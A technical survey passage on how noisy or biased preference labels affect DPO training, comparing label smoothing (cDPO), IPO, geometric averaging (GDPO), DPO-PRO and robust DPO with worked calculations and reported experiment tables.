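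Gao and colleagues simulated preference labels, setting the temperature so that the labels contradicted a reward model, which they treated as the truth, at a chosen rate. For Reddit summaries, a temperature of 0.9 gave 20% contradictions and 1.25 gave 25%. For Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, 0.75 gave 25% and 1.06 gave 30%. Interpolating to a temperature of 1 gives noise rates of about 21% and 29%. If the reward model's scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, labels that fully satisfy DPO's assumption would thus count as 21–29% noise, close to the figure usually quoted for HH-RLHF.

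Evaluator bias can make the worse response win most of the time. Temperature noise never does this, and label flips do it only where the flip rate exceeds one half. Opposite biases in different annotators partly cancel in the data, but a bias that most annotators share does not, and with more labels the model only learns it more precisely. Ferrara and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 simulated annotators, whose bias averaged about 1. The annotators voted on pairs of responses, each ending with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. The language model used the two kinds of signature equally often before DPO, and chose the favoured kind with probability 0.96 afterwards. A moderate bias can have such a large effect because the optimal policy may treat it as reward, and at β = 0.1 a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

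BA-DPO adds the bias term to z inside the loss and learns θₖ together with the policy. It removed 81–95% of the shift in the simulation and about half of the lengthening that DPO caused on MultiPref. However, someone has to name the attribute before BA-DPO can correct for it. We can also learn from the votes only how annotators' biases differ from one another, because a bias that everyone shares produces the same votes as a real difference in quality. Ferrara and colleagues therefore treat whether longer answers are better or annotators merely favour them as a normative question.

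### What DPO does with a wrong label

The gradient weight σ(−z) approaches 1 as the model contradicts a label more strongly. This weighting is sensible if the label is right, since the model has the most to learn from such a pair. Liang and colleagues consider it risky when labels may be wrong, because a strong contradiction is also a sign of a wrong label.

The asymmetry can be calculated for a single pair whose scaled margin z can move freely. With a correct label, gradient descent raises z at a rate proportional to σ(−z). If training is measured as the learning rate times the number of steps, with constants left out, raising z from 0 to 3 takes about 22 units. If a wrong label then replaces the correct one, the margin falls back to 0 in about 4 units. Another 22 units make the model equally confident in the worse response, and further training on the wrong label continues to lower the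 margin because the loss for a pair labelled once has no finite minimum.

Pairs in a real dataset share the model's parameters, so a wrong label also counteracts correct labels on similar pairs. Suppose 100 similar pairs each have a clearly better response, but 20 of the labels are reversed. If the model can't tell the pairs apart, the pushes cancel at the average label, as they do when honest judges disagree. The model then gives the better response a probability of 0.8, and the 20 reversed labels supply half of the total push. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data and random flips, DPO learns the noisy preference q instead of the true preference p, with an error of 2ε · |p − 1/2|. At ε = 0.2, a true preference of 0.90 becomes 0.74. As long as ε is below one half, the model still ranks the two responses correctly, but with too little confidence.

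That result assumes that wrong labels average out against correct ones. A large model trained for long enough can memorise the label of each pair, so the correct labels no longer offset the wrong ones. Liang and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries and measured how often their outputs beat the human-chosen summaries. Their results fit this explanation. With 20% of the labels reversed, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. With no added flips, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 49.0% after the first pass to 53.6% after the second.

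### How much performance falls

Gao and colleagues gave the often repeated warning that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points can lower the win rate by 30. To have a known truth to compare against, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as correct. They then sampled eight responses to each prompt from T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model that was small even by 2024 standards. They used the reward model to label random pairs of these responses, then corrupted the labels with random flips, temperature noise or Gaussian noise at rates from 5% to 50%. After DPO training with β = 0.5, they used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's response beat the starting model's. They ran the experiment on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, repeating each run five to ten times.

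The 30-point loss occurred only above 40% noise, where 10 more points of noise lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Below 30% noise, the same increase lowered it by less than 10 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. Liang and colleagues restate the result as a 10% increase in noise causing a 30% decrease in performance, but omit the condition that the noise must already be above 40%.

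At the same average rate, the three kinds of noise did not differ significantly in the harm they did. Most pairs in this data were close, which may explain why temperature noise was not significantly milder than the others, even though its errors fall mostly on close pairs. All the responses came from one model, and a filter that kept only pairs where a Bradley–Terry judge would be more than 80% sure removed over half the pairs, so the reward difference was below 1.4 in most of them. The filter improved results under temperature and Gaussian noise at every rate, but it did not help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It also relied on the true rewards, which are unavailable in practice. Raising β or the dropout rate did not help and sometimes hurt.

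Liang and colleagues later tested larger models on three datasets, after reversing 20% or 40% of the labels. With GPT-4 as the judge, they compared the models' outputs with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and with the human-chosen summaries for Reddit posts. The table gives the win rates of standard DPO.

| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
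|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowers the win rate by anywhere from 4 points to almost 22, so no single formula can convert noise into lost win rate. The flips also added to whatever noise the data already had. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, reversing 40% at random would raise the total to only 45%, since some of the flips would correct existing errors.

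### When the ranking survives

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li study how much noise the training feedback can contain while the model still ranks new pairs correctly. They measure ranking errors by the population risk, the probability that the margin on a new pair is zero or negative. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC.

Many analyses of learning describe a model at the minimum of its loss. Im and Li follow the model over a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. The training time must satisfy

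t ≤ τ · sin(a)/(4β²D),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate, a is a small constant, and D is the largest curvature of the loss at non-negative margins (1/4 for DPO). This is closer to practice, since developers usually fine-tune for only a few passes, and it excludes the late stage in which a model memorises individual labels.

The theorem treats the preferred answer as one of two tokens. The first token is correct for half of the prompts, and the second is correct for the other half. The model turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector of d numbers, from which a final layer computes the token probabilities. Im and Li assume that the embeddings of each group of prompts follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve wrapped around a sphere. Its density at a point v is proportional to exp(κ · μᵀv), so it is another exponential family. The vector μ is the average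 direction, and κ measures how tightly the points cluster around it. The bound depends on γ = 2κ/d, which adjusts κ for the dimension, and on the angle between the two groups' average directions.

To check the assumption, Im and Li looked at embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that express particular attitudes. The embeddings' lengths varied by less than 1%, and the average cosine similarity between an embedding and its group's mean was 0.96, so the points do lie close to a sphere and cluster. But the high cosine similarity doesn't show that the two groups are far apart, because it could also arise from one large component that all the embeddings share.

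For N training examples and two groups at a sufficiently large angle, the theorem gives a range of flip rates,

0 ≤ ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) ),

within which, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²),

population risk ≤ c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

for some constant c. The bound on the risk does not contain ε. Inside the range, more noise does not weaken the guarantee, and if the data is concentrated enough the risk stays near zero. With d = 512, the exponential factor is 0.00004 for γ = 1/2 but 0.47 for γ = 1/8, which guarantees almost nothing.

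The range widens with more data. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but if it were 1 and γ were 1/2, the range would end at a flip rate of 8% for 1,000 examples, 35% for 10,000 and 45% for 100,000. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). The term 1 − 2ε is the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones, which is 0.2 at a flip rate of 40%. The model therefore needs about 25 times as much data at that rate as it would with clean labels, and about 100 times as much at 45%.

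At a flip rate ε of one half, the expected risk is one half and its second derivative with respect to ε is zero, so the risk rises roughly linearly near that point. Im and Li obtain the same results for temperature noise by converting ω into an equivalent flip rate, with corrections of order 1/d. They also expect the theorem to hold when each example has its own flip rate, with the average replacing ε. Their argument accounts for how many labels are wrong, but it is less convincing for evaluator bias, where the wrong labels share a direction.

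Im and Li ran simulations with a linear model and 512-dimensional data drawn from the assumed distribution. They varied γ from 1/8 to 2 and the size of each group from 200 to 2,000, and averaged 100 runs. As the theorem predicts, accuracy stayed high up to larger flip rates when the data was more concentrated or more plentiful.

They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two passes with DPO, IPO and SLiC, and averaged each result over 10 runs. The data came from Anthropic's evaluation sets, which are cleaner than HH-RLHF, so they had added almost all the noise themselves. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that cannot communicate. The distance between the mean embeddings of the two groups was 5.1 in the safety set and 18.3 in the acausal trade set. Under all three losses,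 accuracy on the acausal trade set stayed high up to a higher flip rate, then fell more steeply towards one half. Accuracy on the safety set approached a steady decline at a much lower flip rate.

Separation also depends on the model. On the safety precautions set, it was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction-tuned model was the most robust of the three on both sets, and the smallest model was the least robust. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and choosing a noise-aware objective if it is low. They did not test whether such an objective would then do better.

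### Why both results can hold

Im and Li found that DPO tolerates heavy noise on some data, while Gao and colleagues found that its performance dropped steeply. In both studies, performance falls slowly at first and fastest as noise nears 50%. A model that still ranks 90% of pairs correctly at 40% noise must fall to chance accuracy, 50%, when noise reaches 50%.

The two results differ in how far the flat part extends, probably in large part because the preferred and rejected responses are easier to tell apart in one than in the other. The statements in Anthropic's sets express an attitude or its opposite, and the model's embeddings distinguish them before training begins. Gao and colleagues compared responses that one model had sampled for the same prompt, and most were close in quality. Sample size is a less likely explanation, because their summarisation set has 93,000 training prompts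 with four pairs each, or about 370,000 pairs, and the win rate still collapsed above 40% noise.

The measured effect of noise also depends on the metric. Population risk depends only on the sign of the margin, whereas a win rate against the starting model depends on how far the policy has moved. If DPO fits the average label perfectly and the better response is always the preferred one in the clean labels, its scaled margin is log[(1 − ε)/ε]. At β = 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used, training multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by 81 at 10% noise, by 5.4 at 30%, by 2.3 at 40% and by 1.5 at 45%. The ranking is correct in all four cases, so the population risk is zero. At 45%, however, the model writes almost the same responses as before training, so its win rate cannot be far above one half.

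## What does softening the labels do?

Standard DPO takes every recorded preference as certain. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in a technical note in November 2023, takes it as probably right. Suppose that labels are wrong at random with probability ε and that we know nothing else about a pair. The recorded label is then right with probability 1 − ε, and cDPO uses this number as the target t. Replacing every hard label with the same softer one is known as label smoothing. The loss for one pair is

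−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log(1 − σ(z)),

which is the DPO loss for the recorded label, weighted by 1 − ε, plus the DPO loss for the opposite label, weighted by ε. The loss code published by PyTorch computes exactly this sum. In TRL, a library for training language models, switching to cDPO means changing one number. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a smoothing value between 0 and 0.5, with a default of 0, which gives standard DPO.

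### Where cDPO stops

Under cDPO, the push towards the recorded label is σ(−z) − ε. As z grows, the push falls to zero at z = log[(1 − ε)/ε] and then changes sign. With ε = 0.2 it reaches zero at z = 1.39, which at β = 0.1 is a log-ratio margin of 13.9. If the margin reaches 20, the push is −0.08 and training reduces the margin, whereas standard DPO would keep increasing it.

Softening the labels limits the damage when a model memorises a wrong label, but the limit is loose at small β. A margin of 13.9 still changes the reference model's odds by a factor of about a million. In a short run at β = 0.1, many pairs may never come near the margin where the gradient reaches zero. For those pairs, softening mostly shrinks the gradient, whose weight at the start of training is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

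Smoothing subtracts the same amount, ε, from the push of a right label and a wrong one, so it can make the wrong label stronger relative to the right one. In the worked pair from earlier, z is 1 when the label is correct and −1 when it is reversed. With ε = 0.2, smoothing reduces the correct label's push from 0.27 to 0.07 and the reversed label's from 0.73 to 0.53. The wrong label therefore pushes almost three times as hard as the right one under DPO, and almost eight times as hard under cDPO.

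In the earlier example of 100 similar pairs with 20 reversed labels, DPO settled at a probability of 0.80 for the better response. cDPO with ε = 0.2 settles at 0.68, because it softens an average label that the errors had already softened. rDPO is designed to remove this bias. cDPO still gives the better response the higher probability, since smoothing moves the average label towards one half but never past it.

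### Why IPO aims for a fixed margin

With hard labels, the best margin is infinite whatever the value of β. Softening the labels makes it finite and inversely proportional to β, so β again controls how far the model moves from the reference. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) analyses how DPO loses this control and proposes identity preference optimisation (IPO) to restore it.

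Their argument starts from an objective that covers both RLHF and DPO. The reward for a response is Ψ(p), where p is the probability that it wins a comparison and Ψ is any function that never decreases. The objective subtracts the usual KL penalty, weighted by β, from this reward. If Ψ(p) is the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

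The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. If A always beats B, the log-odds are infinite and the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero for any finite β.

Small samples of people are often that unanimous, though people in general seldom are. When a dataset has one label per pair, every observed preference is 0 or 1, so a response that appears once and loses is in the same position as B, even if many judges would have liked it.

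Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected by this because developers regularise the reward model. The regularised model underfits the labels, so its reward differences stay finite and the KL penalty keeps its effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

IPO sets Ψ(p) = p. The reward now lies between 0 and 1, so a large enough β always keeps the policy close to the reference model. At the optimum, the margin between two responses equals the difference between their average win probabilities, divided by β. Nobody observes those averages directly, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that single labels can stand in for them. Each recorded pair enters the squared loss twice, once with a target margin of 1/β and once, in reverse order, with a target of 0. The average of these two terms has its minimum halfway between, at h = 1/(2β). In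 terms of the scaled margin, the loss is proportional to

(z − 1/2)².

At β = 0.1, the target margin is 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. At β = 0.5, the target margin is 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7.

The experiments that accompany the argument confirm its mathematics, but they are very small and involve no language model and no wrong labels. In a problem with two actions, where the first always wins and the reference policy is uniform, DPO gives the first action a probability of 1 for every β, while IPO gives it 0.99 at β = 0.1 and 0.62 at β = 1. In another test, the training data consisted of three comparisons that ranked three actions. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top action at every value of β, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform policy as β grew.

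In TRL, the IPO loss averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, whereas the DPO loss sums them. A target margin of 5 per token allows a summed margin of about 500 between two 100-token responses, so a value of β that suits one method is a poor guide to what suits the other.

### How IPO compares with cDPO

For a single hard label, IPO has the same optimum, z = 1/2, as cDPO with a smoothing level of about 0.38. To see whether they also agree when judges differ, suppose that a share q of the labels on one pair favours A. IPO's average loss is then

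q(z − 1/2)² + (1 − q)(z + 1/2)²,

with its minimum at z = q − 1/2. DPO's minimum is at the log-odds of q. The table gives the optimal z for each method, assuming that the margin can move freely.

| Share of labels for A | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.2 | cDPO, ε = 0.378 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
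| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last two columns agree to two decimal places because smoothing this heavy keeps the average target between 0.38 and 0.62, where the log-odds curve is almost straight. For a single pair, IPO therefore has almost the same optimum as label smoothing at 38%. As a result, σ(z) no longer estimates the share of judges who prefer A. When 90% of them do, IPO's optimum gives σ(0.4) = 0.60.

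The two losses still differ in the size of their gradients. Between z = 0 and z = −3, IPO's gradient grows by a factor of seven, and that of cDPO with ε = 0.378 grows by a factor of 4.7. When a label is wrong and the model correctly favours the other response, the label therefore has more influence under IPO than under cDPO.

Both losses are convex, as are all the losses in the family that Tang, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. The slope of a convex loss never decreases as z increases, so the push towards a label never weakens as the model contradicts that label more strongly.

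### Different labels for different pairs

A single smoothing level softens the label by the same amount whether the choice is between a good answer and gibberish or between two nearly equal answers. With extra information about each pair, the target can vary from pair to pair.

Votes are the most direct source of soft labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta et al., 2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, such as the average of several judges' votes. Training on the vote share is equivalent to training on each vote separately. The weakness is the small number of votes. Three judges can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a unanimous vote gives a hard label again, with no finite optimum. A standard statistical remedy is to add one imaginary vote for each side, which changes the share for a 3–0 result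 from 1 to 0.8.

Quality ratings can also supply the target. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes margin matching preference optimisation (MMPO), a 2024 method, as building soft probabilities from differences in relative quality. Following the Bradley–Terry model, one can convert a rating gap into a probability by multiplying the gap by a scale factor and applying σ. With a factor of 1, gaps of 1 and 3 points become targets of 0.73 and 0.95. With a factor of 0.5, they become 0.62 and 0.82. The ratings don't determine this factor, so someone has to choose it or fit it to data.

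Confidence-aware label smoothing, also from 2024, softens each label less the more confident it is. If the model gets two pairs equally wrong, the pair with the more confident label produces the larger update. At z = −1, for example, a target of 0.95 gives a push of 0.68 and a target of 0.6 gives 0.33. A constant smoothing level would give both pairs the same push.

If the confidence comes from a reward model, that model's errors enter the targets. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses this with reward-model distillation, which trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's judgements on pairs that need no labels. The paper acknowledges that this requires a reliable reward model, which developers must learn from potentially noisy preferences. To allow for uncertainty about which reward model is right, the method distils from a family of them. It performed about as well as earlier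 direct methods on unbiased preference data, and better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

### Scaling the margin instead of moving the target

Furuta and colleagues agree that labels should be soft but object to using them as cross-entropy targets. Their alternative, geometric averaging, uses soft labels to reduce a pair's influence without setting a point at which training should stop.

The method replaces the probability of the chosen response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(A)^t · π(B)^(1−t), and swaps the weights for the rejected response. It does this for the trained model and the reference model alike, and ignores the constants that would make the averages sum to one. Taking logarithms, the margin becomes

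[t − (1 − t)] · h = (2t − 1)h.

Applied to DPO, this gives a method called GDPO, with the loss −log σ((2t − 1)z). A label of t = 1 leaves DPO unchanged, and a label of 0.5 removes the pair from training. For anything in between, the push is

(2t − 1) · σ(−(2t − 1)z),

which is always positive.

| Soft label and method | Push at z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.95, soft target | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
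| t = 0.95, GDPO | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| t = 0.55, soft target | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| t = 0.55, GDPO | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At z = 0, where training begins, the two methods produce gradients of the same size. They differ once the model favours one response. If it does so strongly in a near-tie, the soft target moves it back towards even odds, whereas GDPO barely changes it. GDPO's drawback is that it has no finite optimum, even for a pair labelled 0.55. With enough training, it would widen the margin on that pair without limit, as DPO would, but more slowly.

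One of the two arguments that Furuta and colleagues make against soft targets concerns near-ties. A label of 0.5 means that the responses are equally good, and the researchers see no need to force the model to balance their probabilities. Whether they are right depends on where the label came from. If a hundred judges split evenly, 0.5 is real information about the pair, and a model that strongly prefers one response has learned something false. If the label came from a single automated judge, it may only mean that the judge could not distinguish the responses, and it makes sense to ignore the pair.

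The other argument is that good preference estimates don't guarantee good text. A soft target trains the model to match a distribution of preferences, but at generation time a model often outputs its most probable response. Furuta and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible actions, where the reward rises or falls steadily along the range. The training data clustered around two actions, one of them in a low-reward region. cDPO fitted the data accurately, but its most probable action stayed in the low-reward region because the data peaked there. DPO and GDPO moved probability to actions with higher rewards.

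This looks more like a disagreement about β than a fault in the targets. The policy in the simulation is the data distribution multiplied by the exponential of the learned reward, which amounts to β = 1. With accurate rewards, that policy should stay fairly close to the data. A smaller β with the same rewards would also have moved it towards better actions.

#### The 2024 experiments

Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model from 2023, on summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and plans for everyday tasks. They took the preference labels from a larger model, PaLM 2-L, instead of human votes. They prompted it to choose between two responses, converted the probabilities of its two possible answers into a soft label, and averaged over both orders of presentation.

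Most labels in the existing datasets were between 0.95 and 1, so they differed little from binary labels. The researchers therefore paired each dataset's preferred responses with responses written by PaLM 2-L, which produced more closely matched pairs. They also made a skewed version of the planning data without labels of 0.8 or above. PaLM 2-L then judged how often each trained model's responses beat reference responses that PaLM 2-L had also written.

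| Dataset | Fine-tuning only | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpfulness | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmlessness | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Planning | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Planning, skewed | 47.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

GDPO scored 2 to 3 points higher than DPO on all five datasets. cDPO scored far lower on the planning data, especially when the labels were less confident. The gap was wider against reference plans from GPT-4, where cDPO scored 36%, DPO 66% and GDPO 72%.

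cDPO was the best classifier of preferences. All three methods reliably recognised the preferred plan on pairs like those in training. On plans from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to 62% and 66% respectively, GDPO's fell less, and cDPO had the highest average. Soft targets therefore helped estimate preferences, as intended, but did not lead to better plans.

IPO's results depended heavily on the task. It beat DPO on the Reddit summaries and on both sets of dialogues, reaching 91% on helpfulness, but scored only 56% on planning and 48% on the skewed version, no better than fine-tuning alone. Geometric averaging improved IPO on every task, with the largest gain on harmlessness, from 80% to 87%.

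GDPO also needs a larger β than DPO. Since 2t − 1 is below 1 for soft labels, its effective β is smaller than the nominal one. On the planning data, GDPO did best at β = 0.3 and DPO at 0.1. A larger β compensates for the weaker gradients on confident pairs and still leaves near-ties with little influence.

These experiments test the effect of preference strength more than the effect of noisy labels. DPO's hard labels came from the same PaLM 2-L probabilities, with the response above 50% counted as the winner. PaLM 2-L also did the final evaluation. DPO's training labels therefore contained almost no errors by the evaluation's standard, so allowing for label errors could only hurt performance.

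### Planning for a wrong soft label

A soft label can itself be wrong. DPO-PRO, introduced in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), tries to allow for this by training the model against the least favourable preference probability in a range around a given soft score.

Let q be the soft score for A. DPO-PRO considers every probability p′ that satisfies

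(p′ − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q),

where ρ sets the width of the range. For each pair, it uses the p′ that makes the current loss largest. The loss is linear in p′, so the answer is always at one end of the range. If the model favours A, the worst case is q − √(ρq(1 − q)). If it favours B, the worst case is q + √(ρq(1 − q)). Probabilities below 0 or above 1 are cut off at those values. This takes almost no extra computation, unlike earlier robust methods that also guard against changes in the mix of prompts and responses.

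With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the target is about 0.56 when the model ranks A above B and 0.84 when it ranks B above A. The best scaled margin is then 0.22, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary soft target of 0.7.

Kim and colleagues prove that this is the same as adding a penalty to the ordinary soft-label loss. In the notation used here, and as long as nothing is cut off, the penalty is

√(ρq(1 − q)) · |z|.

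DPO-PRO's penalty grows with the model's confidence, |z|, and is heaviest when the soft score is near one half. Like other penalties on an absolute value, it reduces weak signals to exactly zero. At ρ = 0.1, every pair with a soft score between about 0.35 and 0.65 has its optimum at z = 0, the reference model's own odds. DPO-PRO therefore pulls near-ties toward those odds, whereas GDPO leaves them alone.

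If a dataset has only hard labels, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes standard DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing the labels first. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the target is about 0.81 when the model's preference matches the label and 0.995 when it doesn't. If the label is wrong and the model's preference is right, the label would therefore influence training almost as much as under standard DPO, because the penalty discourages confident preferences whether or not they match the label.

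#### What DPO-PRO achieved

Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. They treated a reward model's preference probabilities as the truth and mixed in random flips at rates of 30% and 60%. One baseline was DrDPO, an earlier robust method that accounts for worst-case changes to the whole data distribution. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

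| Method | No added flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DrDPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO came out ahead only at 60% label flips. The workshop paper's text says it had better reward-model scores at all noise levels, but the paper's table shows DPO and DrDPO ahead at 30%. A later version, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), corrects the text to say that DPO-PRO did slightly worse at 30% and better at 60%.

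DPO-PRO may do better at 60% simply because it learns less from misleading data. When more than half the preferences are reversed, the data favours the worse response. At 60%, a clean probability of 0.9 becomes 0.42, and every soft score lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At ρ = 0.1, the optimum for all of these scores is z = 0, so the ideal DPO-PRO model would not move from the reference at all. The result also matters less in practice because few real datasets have more than half their preferences reversed.

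The public-health experiments come closer to the method's intended use. The non-profit ARMMAN runs a mobile health programme for mothers, and its health workers can make only a limited number of calls each week. The language model receives an instruction about which mothers to prioritise and writes a formula for allocating the calls. A formula's quality depends on the allocation it produces, so comparing two formulas is hard. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair ten times, and the share of its votes for one formula over the other served as the soft score.

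In the later paper, which simulated 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week, DPO-PRO achieved higher reward than DPO under human-designed reward functions. At its best setting, ρ = 0.3, the advantage was 6% without added flips and 3.5% with flips at 30%. When GPT-4o-mini judged win rates without added flips, two of the four settings of ρ beat DPO and two did worse.

Robustness does not easily explain some of the results. All the trained methods earned more reward after the researchers added noise. In the workshop version, which used Llama 3 8B, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35% without noise to 64% with it, while DPO's fell from 55% to 45%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already noisy and that extra noise can discourage overfitting. Given swings this large, small differences between methods on this task are probably not meaningful.

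### Does it matter which pair gets which label?

Pair-specific soft labels might help because they describe each pair correctly, or because any softening restrains the model. Lin and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in September 2026 by reassigning the same soft labels among the pairs.

They started with targets between 0.905 and 0.995. A simple classifier set each pair's target according to how strongly the features of the two responses predicted the recorded preference. They then trained reward models in three ways. In the first, they kept each target with its own pair. In the second, they shuffled the targets among pairs from the same source, which left the overall distribution of labels unchanged. In the third, they gave every pair from a source that source's average target, as label smoothing would. Models trained on hard labels served as the baseline.

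Lin and colleagues trained each model on about 100,000 pairs and tested it on 22,561 pairs with new prompts. They measured accuracy and the average size of the reward margin, with the latter expressed as a fraction of its value under hard labels. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the averages over three runs were as follows.

| Soft targets | Margin retained | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
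|---|---|---|
| Kept with their pairs | 0.896 | +0.003 |
| Same average for all | 0.829 | −0.091 |
| Shuffled | 0.818 | +0.067 |

The size of the margins depends on which pair gets which target. Shuffling the targets doesn't change the average margin they imply, yet it reduced the model's margin by another 8% of the hard-label margin. Lin and colleagues attribute this to shared parameters. If every pair changed the model in the same way, the effects of shuffling would cancel. But pairs differ, so a target attached to the wrong pair changes the model in a different direction.

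Correctly placed targets kept larger margins than shuffled ones under all five reward-model losses, by 0.064 to 0.095. With three new random shuffles and three training runs for each, their margins were again larger in all nine cases, by an average of 0.076.

The accuracy of all the soft-label models stayed within one percentage point of their hard-label baselines, so correct placement did not help the models pick the preferred response more often. Larger margins are not better in themselves, because scaling up every reward by the same factor would enlarge them without adding information.

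Smaller margins even came with an apparent benefit, which was that the reward became less sensitive to superficial edits. Lin and colleagues measured how much the reward changed when they edited responses, for instance by lengthening them or adding words of agreement. With the Bradley–Terry loss, shuffled targets reduced this sensitivity the most and correctly placed ones the least. But under NormBT, which adjusts each pair's weight for the distance between the two responses' representations, correctly placed targets reduced sensitivity more than uniform ones did.

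The targets in this study departed from 1 by only 4% on average, so it did not test the near-ties on which cDPO and GDPO differ most. It also covered only reward models. Lin and colleagues list training language models on these rewards as a next step, and until that is done, the effect of label placement on generated text is unknown.

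## Can the effect of flipped labels be removed rather than damped?

Random flips turn a clean preference probability p into q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p. Anyone who knows the flip rate ε can reverse this step, provided that ε is below one half:

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Softened labels move the model's probabilities further from p, but two other losses recover p. Robust DPO (rDPO) changes the loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. The noisy likelihood keeps DPO's logarithmic loss and includes the flips in the model's predictions.

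### Cancelling the flips in the loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every preference has the same known probability ε of being reversed. Write ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for the DPO loss on the recorded label, so that ℓ(−z) is the loss on the opposite label. cDPO adds the two, with weights 1 − ε and ε. rDPO subtracts the second and rescales:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

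At ε = 0.2 this is 4/3 of the loss on the recorded label minus 1/3 of the loss on its reverse.

The proof that the flips cancel takes a few lines. Measure z in favour of the clean label. With probability 1 − ε the record is right and the loss is the one above. With probability ε the record is reversed, z changes sign, and the loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) − εℓ(z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over both cases, the coefficient of ℓ(z) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1, and the coefficient of ℓ(−z) is [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)]/(1 − 2ε) = 0. The average loss is therefore ℓ(z), the DPO loss on the clean label.

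The proof does not depend on the shape of ℓ, so Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same correction to IPO, SLiC and the reward models used in RLHF. For IPO, the correction moves the target for a single label from z = 1/2 to z = 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), or 0.83 at ε = 0.2. The corrected IPO loss still has a finite minimum, unlike the corrected logistic loss.

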